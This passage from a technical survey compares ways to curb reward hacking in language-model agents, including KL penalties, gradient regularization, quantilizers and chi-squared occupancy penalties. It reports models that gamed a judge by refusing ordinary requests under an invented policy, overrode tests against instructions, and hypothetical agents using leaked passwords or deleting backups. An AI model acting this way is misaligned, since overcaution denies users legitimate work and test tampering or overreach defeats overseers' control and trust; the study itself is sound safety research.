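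GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, but inspection showed that the Llama model had learned to deceive it. The Llama model refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, rated this model's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B's scores, the supposed true reward, could themselves be exploited, so high scores from a stronger judge did not show that training had worked.

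The researchers used no KL penalty in that run, and their sweep did not include judges that reason. A penalty might have been more useful there. The reference model would almost never write such a refusal, so making it common would add many nats of KL divergence, although the repetitive text that followed would add less. The model's scores rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, and a penalty might have delayed the discovery further. The experiments with simple coding exploits do not test this possibility.

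### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the measured reward, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its score. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer only when it has a particular format. If the true quality of answers changes more smoothly, such a peak is a sign that the measured reward is wrong.

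Their method maximizes

E[r] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average measured reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the parameters would greatly change the reward. Penalizing it steers training toward flatter regions, however far they lie from the reference policy. To estimate this penalty's effect on an update, the software calculates the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small shift, then compares the two.

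In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved school mathematics problems and a slightly larger model judged its answers. During ordinary training, the gradient grew sharply as the model began to hack the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse. The paper also reports that gradient regularization gave better results than a KL penalty when the reward came from human preferences, and led to less fixation on answer format when fixed rules checked the mathematics.

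The paper finds a use for the KL penalty when developers reset its reference during training. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, resets led to flatter regions, more accurate rewards and better summaries. This supports using resets to improve preference training, but they still have their drawback as a brake.

The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits language models exactly. The method also offers no protection against a flat region where the reward is wrong. Overriding a test may fall in such a region. Wong and colleagues' model replaced the tests in many ways, including with empty functions and with checks that printed results without comparing them, and all of these could earn full reward. Small changes to such an answer would not lower its score, so gradient regularization might do little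 to discourage it.

### No direct test of permissions

No published experiment appears to have varied the KL penalty and measured whether a tool-using agent exceeded its permissions or the scope of its task. UK AISI's runs come closest because the prompt prohibited the exploits, but the models only submitted code and had no credentials or access to other people's systems. The next table shows how narrow the available evidence is.

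| Experiment | Values of β | What the models exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, main runs | 0, 0.005, 0.02 | Tests, against instructions | Hacking at most values, faster at low β |
| UK AISI, larger Olmo model | 0, 0.005, 0.02, 0.1 | Tests, against instructions | Hacking most consistent at low β |
| Damani and colleagues, Countdown-Code | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | An editable test | More than 96% hacking at all values |
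| Wong and colleagues | 0.001 only | A replaceable test function | Hacking in all ten unmonitored runs |
| Liu and colleagues | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | A language model's scores | Similar hacking at all values |

These results are good evidence that a small coefficient does not reliably prevent a simple exploit, but poor evidence about strong penalties and hard budgets. Among the language-model experiments described here, only Cohen and colleagues' test with the Mixtral teacher imposed a hard KL budget, and that test set no permissions that the agent could exceed.

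Results on test tampering could also be a poor guide to how well the penalty restrains other overreach. The exploits in these experiments were short, and most worked on every problem. The same β should restrain a long, original break-in better, but it might do no better, or even worse, against a single command that uses a password left in a log.

A direct test would give agents tools and clear limits on their access, and include some tasks they could complete only by exceeding those limits. It would compare KL coefficients up to at least 0.3 on a pass/fail reward of 1, as well as hard KL budgets for whole trajectories. The researchers would need to report the total KL divergence per trajectory and the reference policy's violation rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent violates its permissions in fewer than one trajectory in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trajectories without a violation.

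## Quantilization as a limit on how far any behavior's probability can rise

A KL budget limits only the average log ratio between two policies, so the probability of a single rare act can still rise almost a millionfold. Quantilization caps the increase for each act separately. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. She wanted to design an agent that does better than people but seldom takes the strange shortcuts that come from maximizing an incomplete goal.

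A quantilizer needs a measured reward and a base distribution that gives each action's probability in ordinary conduct. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. For a language-model agent, the reference policy is the obvious base.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under the base policy add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to those probabilities. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of what the base policy would do. When q is 1, it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it approaches always taking the highest-scoring action the base policy could produce.

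Suppose an agent needs a figure from a file it has no permission to open. The table gives invented rewards and base probabilities for five actions, then shows how often three quantilizers take each one.

| Action | Reward | Base | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a password left in a log | 1.0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Ask the owner until an answer comes | 0.9 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
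| Work out the figure from other records | 0.7 | 15% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Ask the owner once | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Report that the file is locked | 0.1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward | – | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

At q = 0.1, the first two actions account for 5 percentage points of the base distribution, and the quantilizer takes the other 5 from the third action. Dividing by 0.1 gives the three actions probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. The agent earns almost twice the base's average reward and uses the password one time in ten. At q = 0.01, it uses the password every time.

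### The limit on expected cost

No quantilizer in the table takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base does. With P for the base and Q for the quantilizer, this cap is Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, measured in any way that never gives a negative number. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ P(a) · c(a)/q = E_P[c]/q.

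A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. Because the proof assumes only that c is never negative, it covers harms that nobody listed in advance. If c is 1 for every overreaching act and 0 for everything else, a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to overreach as the base. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it.

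Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected reward of all policies whose expected cost stays within 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. If a policy took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base, it would exceed that limit under a cost function that assigned cost only to that action. Every qualifying policy must therefore take each action at most 1/q times as often as the base. To maximize expected reward under this cap, a policy raises the highest-scoring actions to their caps and drops the rest, as a quantilizer does.

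Taylor proves that quantilizers are optimal against the worst possible cost function. A developer who knows that using the password is harmful can forbid it and do better than any quantilizer in the table, so the result matters for harms that developers can't specify.

### Comparison with a KL budget

When the cutoff falls between two actions, as it does at q = 0.2, every action the quantilizer can take has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1/q, so the KL divergence from the base is ln(1/q), or 1.61 nats. If the cutoff splits an action, the divergence is slightly lower. Any policy that respects the cap has a divergence of at most ln(1/q), because an average of log ratios can't exceed the largest one.

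A policy can have about the same KL divergence as a 0.2-quantilizer and still raise one behavior's probability much further. Raising use of the password from 1% to 50% also takes about 1.61 nats, but the 0.2-quantilizer uses the password only 5% of the time.

The gap is much wider for rare acts. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has a q of e^−10, or 1 in 22,026. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to at most 2.2%, compared with 76% under a plain KL budget of the same size. It can raise a one-in-a-trillion act to at most 1 in 45 million. To keep an act below 1%, developers would need a base policy that commits it less than once in 2.2 million attempts. Under the KL budget, the base probability would have to be below 1 in 10^437. A good reference policy might meet the first requirement for some kinds of overreach.

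The cap limits useful solutions just as strictly. If the base produces a permitted solution once in a million attempts, the same quantilizer produces it at most 2.2% of the time.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A cap on every probability ratio also rules out the catastrophic version of Goodhart's law, in which a policy earns unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence. The cost bound gives a more general guarantee. Let the cost c be the amount by which the measured reward overstates the true one. If this error has a finite average under the base, its average under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as large. Suppose scores start at 1 and exceed any higher value t with probability 1/t². The base then averages 2, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which samples only from scores above 10, averages 20. The quantilizer's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, and other policies within that limit can have arbitrarily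 high averages.

Quantilizers are also insensitive to extreme scores because they use only the ranking. A score of one million raises a trajectory's probability no more than a score just above the cutoff does. Errors may still account for most of the selected trajectories' high scores, so the cap limits the damage but doesn't ensure any real improvement.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a simple approximation to a quantilizer. It draws N outputs from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its base probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap.

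Its KL divergence is lower. Assume that no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given output. The likelihood ratio of that output under best-of-N is N · u^(N−1), which reaches N only at the very top. Under best-of-N the average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is

ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100, the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, about one nat less than for the 0.01-quantilizer. The selected output comes from the top 1/N of the base distribution only about 63% of the time. To imitate a quantilizer more closely, the software can draw 1,000 outputs and pick one of the best 100 at random, which makes no output more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

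With rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty also has likelihood ratios capped at e^(1/β). At DeepSeek's β of 0.001 that cap is e^1000, which is no limit in practice, but a β of 0.43 gives a cap of 10. The next table compares four methods with this cap on the two tasks from the earlier calculation. On the possible task, the reference policy succeeds by permitted means in 10% of attempts and by forbidden means in 0.1%. On the impossible task, it succeeds only by forbidden means, again in 0.1% of attempts.

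| Method | Possible task: permitted success | Impossible task: forbidden success |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.43 | 52% | 1% |
| Best of 10 | 65% | 1% |
| Random pick from the best 100 of 1,000 | 96% | 1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 99% | 1% |

All four limit overreach to 1% where nothing else works, but they differ greatly in how often they succeed by permitted means. This is an example of Taylor's optimality result. The quantilizer's advantage depends on the reference policy commonly taking a permitted route. If the reference policy solved the possible task by permitted means only once in 1,000 attempts, the 0.1-quantilizer would succeed about 1% of the time.

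Best-of-N poses a practical problem for agents that it doesn't pose for text generation. Drawing ten trajectories means running the agent ten times, and if one run uses a stolen password, choosing a different run afterward doesn't undo the break-in. The method limits overreach as intended only if the runs happen in an isolated copy of the environment, or if the agent drafts several plans and carries out only the selected one.

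A ratio cap does not prevent reward hacking either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-N, the true reward typically rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the setting at which to stop.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

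Their basic quantilizer doesn't rely on human conduct. It explores until it has visited every state, lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose that at most a fraction f of the states give false readings, and that for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states make the list. In the worst case, every false state is on the list and is worth nothing. Such states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the list, so the average true reward is at least

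δ · [1 − f/(1 − δ)].

The best choice of δ is 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². With one false state in 1,000, the guarantee is 0.94 out of a possible 1. Everitt and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents can end up with almost nothing under the same assumptions, because they seek out the false state.

An experiment tested this in a grid of 25 squares. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, between one and four squares were truly worth 0.9, and empty squares gave 0.1. The experiment compared Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with quantilizers at δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, running each 100 times for a million steps. All three thresholds exclude the empty squares, so an ideal quantilizer would choose evenly among the rest and earn the average shown in the last column.

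| Squares worth 0.9 | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilizers, true reward | Ideal quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers beat Q-learning throughout and came close to the ideal when there were several good squares. With only one good square, they did much worse than the ideal, and the weakest result came at δ = 0.8, the value given by the formula. The theory doesn't explain this shortfall. Results also varied greatly between runs because an agent that happened to pick the false square stayed there.

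Everitt and colleagues warn against choosing at random among high-scoring policies, because many of them may collect their reward from the same false state, and random choice among those offers no protection. Their general quantilizer therefore chooses among policies that earn reward in different states, but they call it impractical because it needs far too much data and computation. Coding agents present the same problem, since a model can override a test function in many ways and the reference policy's probabilities for all of them add up.

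### When imitation or optimization does better

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asks when quantilization reduces reward hacking, which he calls specification gaming. He splits the true reward into an explicit part that the designer wrote down and an implicit part that the agent can learn about only from demonstrations. The demonstrations are adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k.

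If the implicit part contains only hidden costs, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its explicit reward minus k/q. With a well-chosen q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee can fail if ordinary actions also have hidden benefits. Suppose 90% of demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden cost of 9. The demonstrations average zero, but if the costly actions score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer takes only those and has an average hidden cost of 9. MIRI reports that Taylor had noted the same weakness for cases where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

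Carey proves that when hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When hidden costs have a known maximum but benefits do not, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee. For overreach, assuming that only costs are hidden is often reasonable, because the main concern is harm that the score doesn't measure. It is less reasonable where people routinely do useful things that no score measures, such as warning a colleague about a fault.

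Carey then tested quantilization in three simulated tasks. He ranked human demonstrations by the explicit reward and trained a network to imitate the best fraction q, with q as low as 0.01.

| Task | Demonstrations | Explicit reward | How the optimizer gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill short of the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
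| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines is too strong, because imitation was one of the baselines.

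The results also didn't match the theory. Quantilization did best in Hopper, although only Video Pinball had a guarantee, because its implicit reward was never positive. Carey points out that a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates a true quantilizer. The amount of data probably mattered too, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. In Hopper, leaning forward correlated with good hopping in the human demonstrations, so selecting for it picked out better hoppers. Quantilization improves on imitation when the measured reward tracks the true reward within the range of ordinary behavior, even if the two diverge outside it.

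### Versions for language models

Language models remove one obstacle in Carey's experiments, since developers can sample from the base as often as they like. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a generative model as the base and returning the best of several samples. With a single sample, the system is no more capable than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are unlikely under the base. The post suggests prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person. This improves the base without stronger selection, but makes the system somewhat less safe.

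*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses whose reward estimate is uncertain and then applies best-of-N, presenting this as an alternative to keeping the selected distribution close to the base. The two are compatible, because best-of-N raises any response's probability by at most a factor of N, however the samples are scored. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines how closely best-of-N resembles the best policy under a KL budget that grows with response length. Even if the two were close in KL divergence, the second policy could still raise some response's probability by more than a factor of N.

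*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the likelihood ratio of a new policy to one that already meets a safety requirement. The method is conformal, meaning it uses observed outcomes to set a limit with a statistical guarantee. This could help a developer choose the cap for harms frequent enough to observe, but it would help less with break-ins that the safe policy almost never attempts.

Training a model to be a quantilizer is harder than selecting among its samples. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls it an open problem. Fine-tuning a model on its best-scoring samples resembles Carey's method, but the resulting network may exceed the cap. Repeating the process also multiplies the caps, so three rounds at q = 0.1 allow a behavior's probability to rise by a factor of up to 1,000.

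Developers could in principle enforce a cap while an ordinarily trained agent runs. Software can divide the probability that the trained policy gives to everything the agent has written so far by the probability that the reference policy gives to it. It could stop the agent and call a person before any command that would push this ratio above 1/q. No completed trajectory would then be more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and the same would hold for any class of trajectories, including all those with overreach. But harmless changes raise the ratio too. If useful training in mathematics takes about 42 nats, as in the earlier illustration, the agent would exceed a cap of 22,026 on almost every problem, even without doing anything wrong.

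### Choosing the base and the fraction

A quantilizer limits a behavior's probability only relative to the reference policy, so the guarantee is weak for anything the reference policy already does often. If the reference policy tampers with tests in 10% of attempts, the same rate as in the Countdown-Code experiment's demonstrations, a 0.1-quantilizer may tamper every time.

Quantilization also shares a weakness with KL regularization when the base only imitates trusted people. If people never use the password but the imitation uses it 1% of the time, the 0.1-quantilizer in the first table uses it 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about new situations also applies to quantilizers. Their proof limits the likelihood ratio of the reward-seeking policy to 2^Δ, where Δ is the length in bits of the extra program, so a quantilizer with q below 2^(−Δ) permits that policy.

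With a larger q, a cap protects much better than a KL budget even here. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to seek reward in some new situation. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise this to at most 1 in 10,000, while a KL budget of the same 4.6 nats allows about 38%. If the pessimistic imitator were the base, the cap would also hold relative to the policy of the people being imitated, provided their true policy is in the imitator's top set.

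To choose q, a developer must estimate how much hidden harm the base does. Suppose the hidden harm in the first table averages k under the base. The guaranteed reward is then the quantilizer's average reward minus k/q. With k at 0.02, the guarantee peaks at about 0.66 when q = 0.2 and falls to −1 when q = 0.01. With k at 0.1, the best q is 0.7. A developer who underestimates k will choose too small a q and won't see the mistake in the measured reward, which keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because it gives developers a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

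### Many steps

Caps multiply when an agent quantilizes at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory. Even a q of 0.9, which discards only the worst-scoring tenth of the options at each step, lets a trajectory's probability rise by a factor of up to (1/0.9)^100, or about 37,600, over 100 steps. That is looser than the cap of about 22,000 for a single quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats.

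If each step does its own separate harm, unaffected by earlier steps, the cost bound applies to every step and the total harm is still at most 1/q times the base's. An agent that answers 100 unrelated emails is roughly in this position. The bound on each step guarantees very little about total harm when the harm comes from steps combined, as in a break-in, which can consist of 100 commands that are each common in system administration and harmful only together.

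Quantilizing complete trajectories restores the original guarantee, but one small cap then covers all of the agent's actions together. A cap of 10 spread evenly over 100 steps lets each choice become only about 2.3% more likely than under the base policy. Such an agent would struggle on long tasks that require many good decisions the base policy rarely makes.

### Delegation and successors

An agent that settles for good-enough results might still build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get them. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing a task to a maximizer, because the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do so as the base distribution.

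That reply is weaker for software agents than for the people Taylor's paper discusses. Programmers routinely write optimization scripts, start automated searches and launch other agents. If a reference policy trained on their work hands a hard problem to an unrestricted optimizer in 5% of trajectories, a 0.05-quantilizer may do so every time, and the cap applies only to the decision to start the optimizer, not to the optimizer's own choices.

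*Embedded Agency* raises a related objection about agents that improve themselves or build new ones. A quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors quantilize, and a successor that optimizes harder would usually score higher. Developers would therefore have to enforce the cap from outside the agent and apply it to every program and subagent the agent starts.

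## Penalizing changed outcomes instead of changed tokens

KL penalties and quantilizer caps both depend on how unlikely an agent's tokens are, which can have little to do with the tokens' effects. Suppose an agent writes a plan and then frees up space on a server. After training, one version of the agent words its plan differently but leaves the server exactly as the reference policy would have. At 30 points in the plan, it always uses a phrase that the reference policy would choose one time in four, so its KL divergence is 30 × ln 4, or about 42 nats. Another version keeps the reference policy's wording but always adds a command that deletes the backups, which the reference policy adds once in 50 trajectories. Its divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, so the KL penalty is more than ten times as large for the harmless change as for the destructive one.

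A penalty on outcomes would compare the states of the server instead of the tokens. The penalty for deleting the backups would still be 3.9 nats, but there would be none for rewording the plan. Developers could then raise the KL coefficient far enough to discourage the deletion without discouraging changes of style.

### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty of this kind. It uses the occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of state and action pairs, that a policy reaches in its environment. For a state s and an action a, they define it as

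μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · (1 if the agent is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0) ],

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the reward depends only on states and actions, a policy's average reward is the average over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore do equally well by any such reward, including one that nobody has written down.

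Small changes in action can add up to large changes in outcome. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that often gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its actions look much like the reference policy's at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that penalties on action distributions can't guarantee against such failures. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that the agent can never leave. The reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step, and training raises this to 2%. The divergence is only about 0.004 nats at each step spent in the good state, but with γ at 0.99, the agent's discounted share of time there falls from a half to about a third. With a longer horizon and rarer exits, the divergence per step shrinks toward zero while the damage stays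 about the same.

The theorem depends on averaging the penalty over steps, which hides concentrated drift as per-token figures do. In the counterexample, the total over the stay remains about 0.13 nats however long the horizon. By the data-processing inequality, the total action-based KL divergence, with the same discounting, is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. An occupancy penalty is therefore no larger for a harmful outcome than a penalty on the whole trajectory would be. Its advantage is that it is smaller for changes that don't affect the outcome.

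### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for a proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. They require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy reaches. This excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as one for the exact opposite of the goal, even though training on them would also make things worse.

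For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys under ordinary human driving, because cars move faster when traffic flows well. In the traffic simulation, a trained car stopped on an on-ramp and blocked the cars behind it indefinitely. Highway traffic sped up, which raised the average speed. Average speed had tracked short journeys only for the kind of driving the designers had in mind.

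The main theorem limits how much true reward a policy π can lose. Let J be average reward, σ its standard deviation under the reference policy, and a tilde the proxy. Then

[J(π) − J(ref)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J̃(π) − J̃(ref)] / σ̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²] },

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

χ² = E[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) ] − 1,

averaged over what the trained policy does.

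To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues first rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. They then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and it has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another can't change a quantity's average by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √[(1 − r²) · χ²] of the proxy's improvement, and the true reward must account for the rest.

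With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a policy that improves the proxy by more than 0.44 standard deviations must also improve the true reward. With a correlation of 0.5, it would need 0.87. The theorem leads to the training objective

maximize J̃(π) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²).

A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy can make the lower bound positive, and the researchers construct cases where none can. It also doesn't cover policies that reach states the reference policy never reaches.

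Choosing λ is the harder problem for overreach, because r depends on the unknown true reward. Suppose the reference policy passes a test half the time, and the true reward is the test result minus 1,000 if the agent broke into another system. If the reference policy breaks in once in a million attempts, regardless of the test result, the correlation r between the test result and the true reward is only about 0.45, and λ should also be about 0.45. A developer who inspected 10,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing no break-in. The test result and the true reward would then seem perfectly correlated, and the formula would set λ to zero.

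On an impossible task, where only forbidden means can pass the test, the proxy isn't positively correlated with what the designers want. Mixing such tasks with ordinary ones can hide this. The definition also concerns average reward, so an agent that sometimes exceeds its permissions but does better overall would not count as hacking its reward.

### Charging for large likelihood ratios

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself. Raising an act's probability from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.61 nats and a χ² of about 24. If the act starts at one in a million, the figures are 6.2 nats and about 250,000. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds only about 1.2 nats to the KL divergence in this example but multiplies χ² by about ten.

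A limit on χ² is stricter than a KL budget but looser than a quantilizer's cap on every ratio. A cap of 22,026 keeps χ² at or below 22,025, which keeps the KL divergence within 10 nats. The next table compares the three limits, treating a whole trajectory as one choice.

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million act | Highest probability of a one-in-a-trillion act | Reference probability that keeps an act below 1% |
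|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 39% | 1 in 10^437 |
| χ² of 22,025 | 15% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 220 million |
| Ratio cap of 22,026 | 2.2% | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

A chi-squared penalty can sharply separate common routes from rare ones. When a single task has two outcomes and training raises the probability of the rewarded one from p to x, √χ² equals (x − p)/√[p(1 − p)]. The reward and the penalty then both grow in proportion to x − p, so the best policy either keeps the probability at p or raises it to 1. It stays at p if λ exceeds √[p(1 − p)].

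With the chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.1, the agent would learn to succeed almost always on the possible task described earlier, which the reference policy passes about 10% of the time, because λ is below that task's threshold of 0.30. About 99% of the agent's successes would use permitted means. On the impossible task, the reference policy takes the forbidden route once in 1,000 attempts and the threshold is 0.03. λ is above that threshold, so overreach would stay at 0.1%. By comparison, an ideal KL penalty at β = 0.2 gives 93% permitted success on the possible task and 13% overreach on the impossible one. However, the chi-squared penalty would also block a permitted solution that the reference policy finds only once in 1,000 attempts.

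Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached chi-squared divergence from a different problem, learning from a limited set of human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it treats β · ln(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response. Their method, χPO, uses

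β · [ π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) ]

instead, a change of one line in the code. Suppose the data favor one response over another by a reward of 10β, and the other response keeps its reference probability. DPO would raise the favored response's likelihood ratio to about 22,000, but χPO would raise it only to about 9.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of preference data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the target policy. They measure coverage by the average likelihood ratio, which is χ² plus 1. Algorithms without χPO's protection may need data that cover every policy the model could represent. The result addresses mistakes caused by too few ranked pairs. More pairs will not correct the judgments of people who see only a finished task and never learn that the agent used a stolen password. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, a task that involves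 no permissions.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Training software can calculate a token's probability exactly, but not how often a policy reaches a state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. If the discriminator learns perfectly, its output d equals ln(μ_π/μ_ref).

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats a cycle. It runs both policies, updates the discriminator on the results, and estimates χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the trained policy's data. It then trains the policy on the adjusted reward

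R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) · e^(d(s, a)).

For an occupancy-based KL penalty, it subtracts λ · d instead. In the glucose simulation, the discriminator's output was close to the correct log ratio.

The exponential makes the chi-squared version fragile. If each trajectory is treated as one choice, an act with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the trained policy and one in a trillion under the reference adds 10,000 to χ². A batch of 512 trajectories would usually miss that act, so the estimate would usually be far too low and occasionally jump. The researchers capped the penalty and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but any cap weakens the penalty on the very rare acts that chi-squared was supposed to penalize more strongly.

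### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short journeys.
- In a pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
- In the glucose simulation, the proxy put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looked watered.
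- A 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the scores of a small reward model, while a much larger one supplied the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better. Where the researchers tried occupancy penalties both on states alone and on state-action pairs, the table shows the better result from their main comparison.

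| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action-based KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
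| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action-based | 16.94 | – |

The glucose result is the strongest evidence for penalizing changed outcomes. With an action-based KL penalty, no coefficient produced a policy better than the reference. An occupancy-based chi-squared penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

In traffic, the action-based KL penalty already closed about 70% of that gap, and the occupancy chi-squared penalty closed 84%. The choice of state description also mattered, since a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, barely better than the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, even the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap, and KL did slightly better than chi-squared. The tomato result for occupancy KL is somewhat too low, since the detailed results include 7.62 at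 another coefficient, but chi-squared was still clearly better.

The difference was smallest for the chatbot, at 0.13, which was less than the variation between KL runs. But chi-squared was more reliable. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tried, compared with two for KL. At its best coefficient, no chi-squared run hacked the reward, but one KL run did, and that run's answers beat the reference model's only 12% of the time.

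This comparison probably understates what a KL penalty can do. The researchers added both penalties to the loss, where their KL term, the K3 estimator, does little against rare acts. Their chi-squared term doesn't have this fault, because it keeps half the correct gradient and adds the reversed KL gradient.

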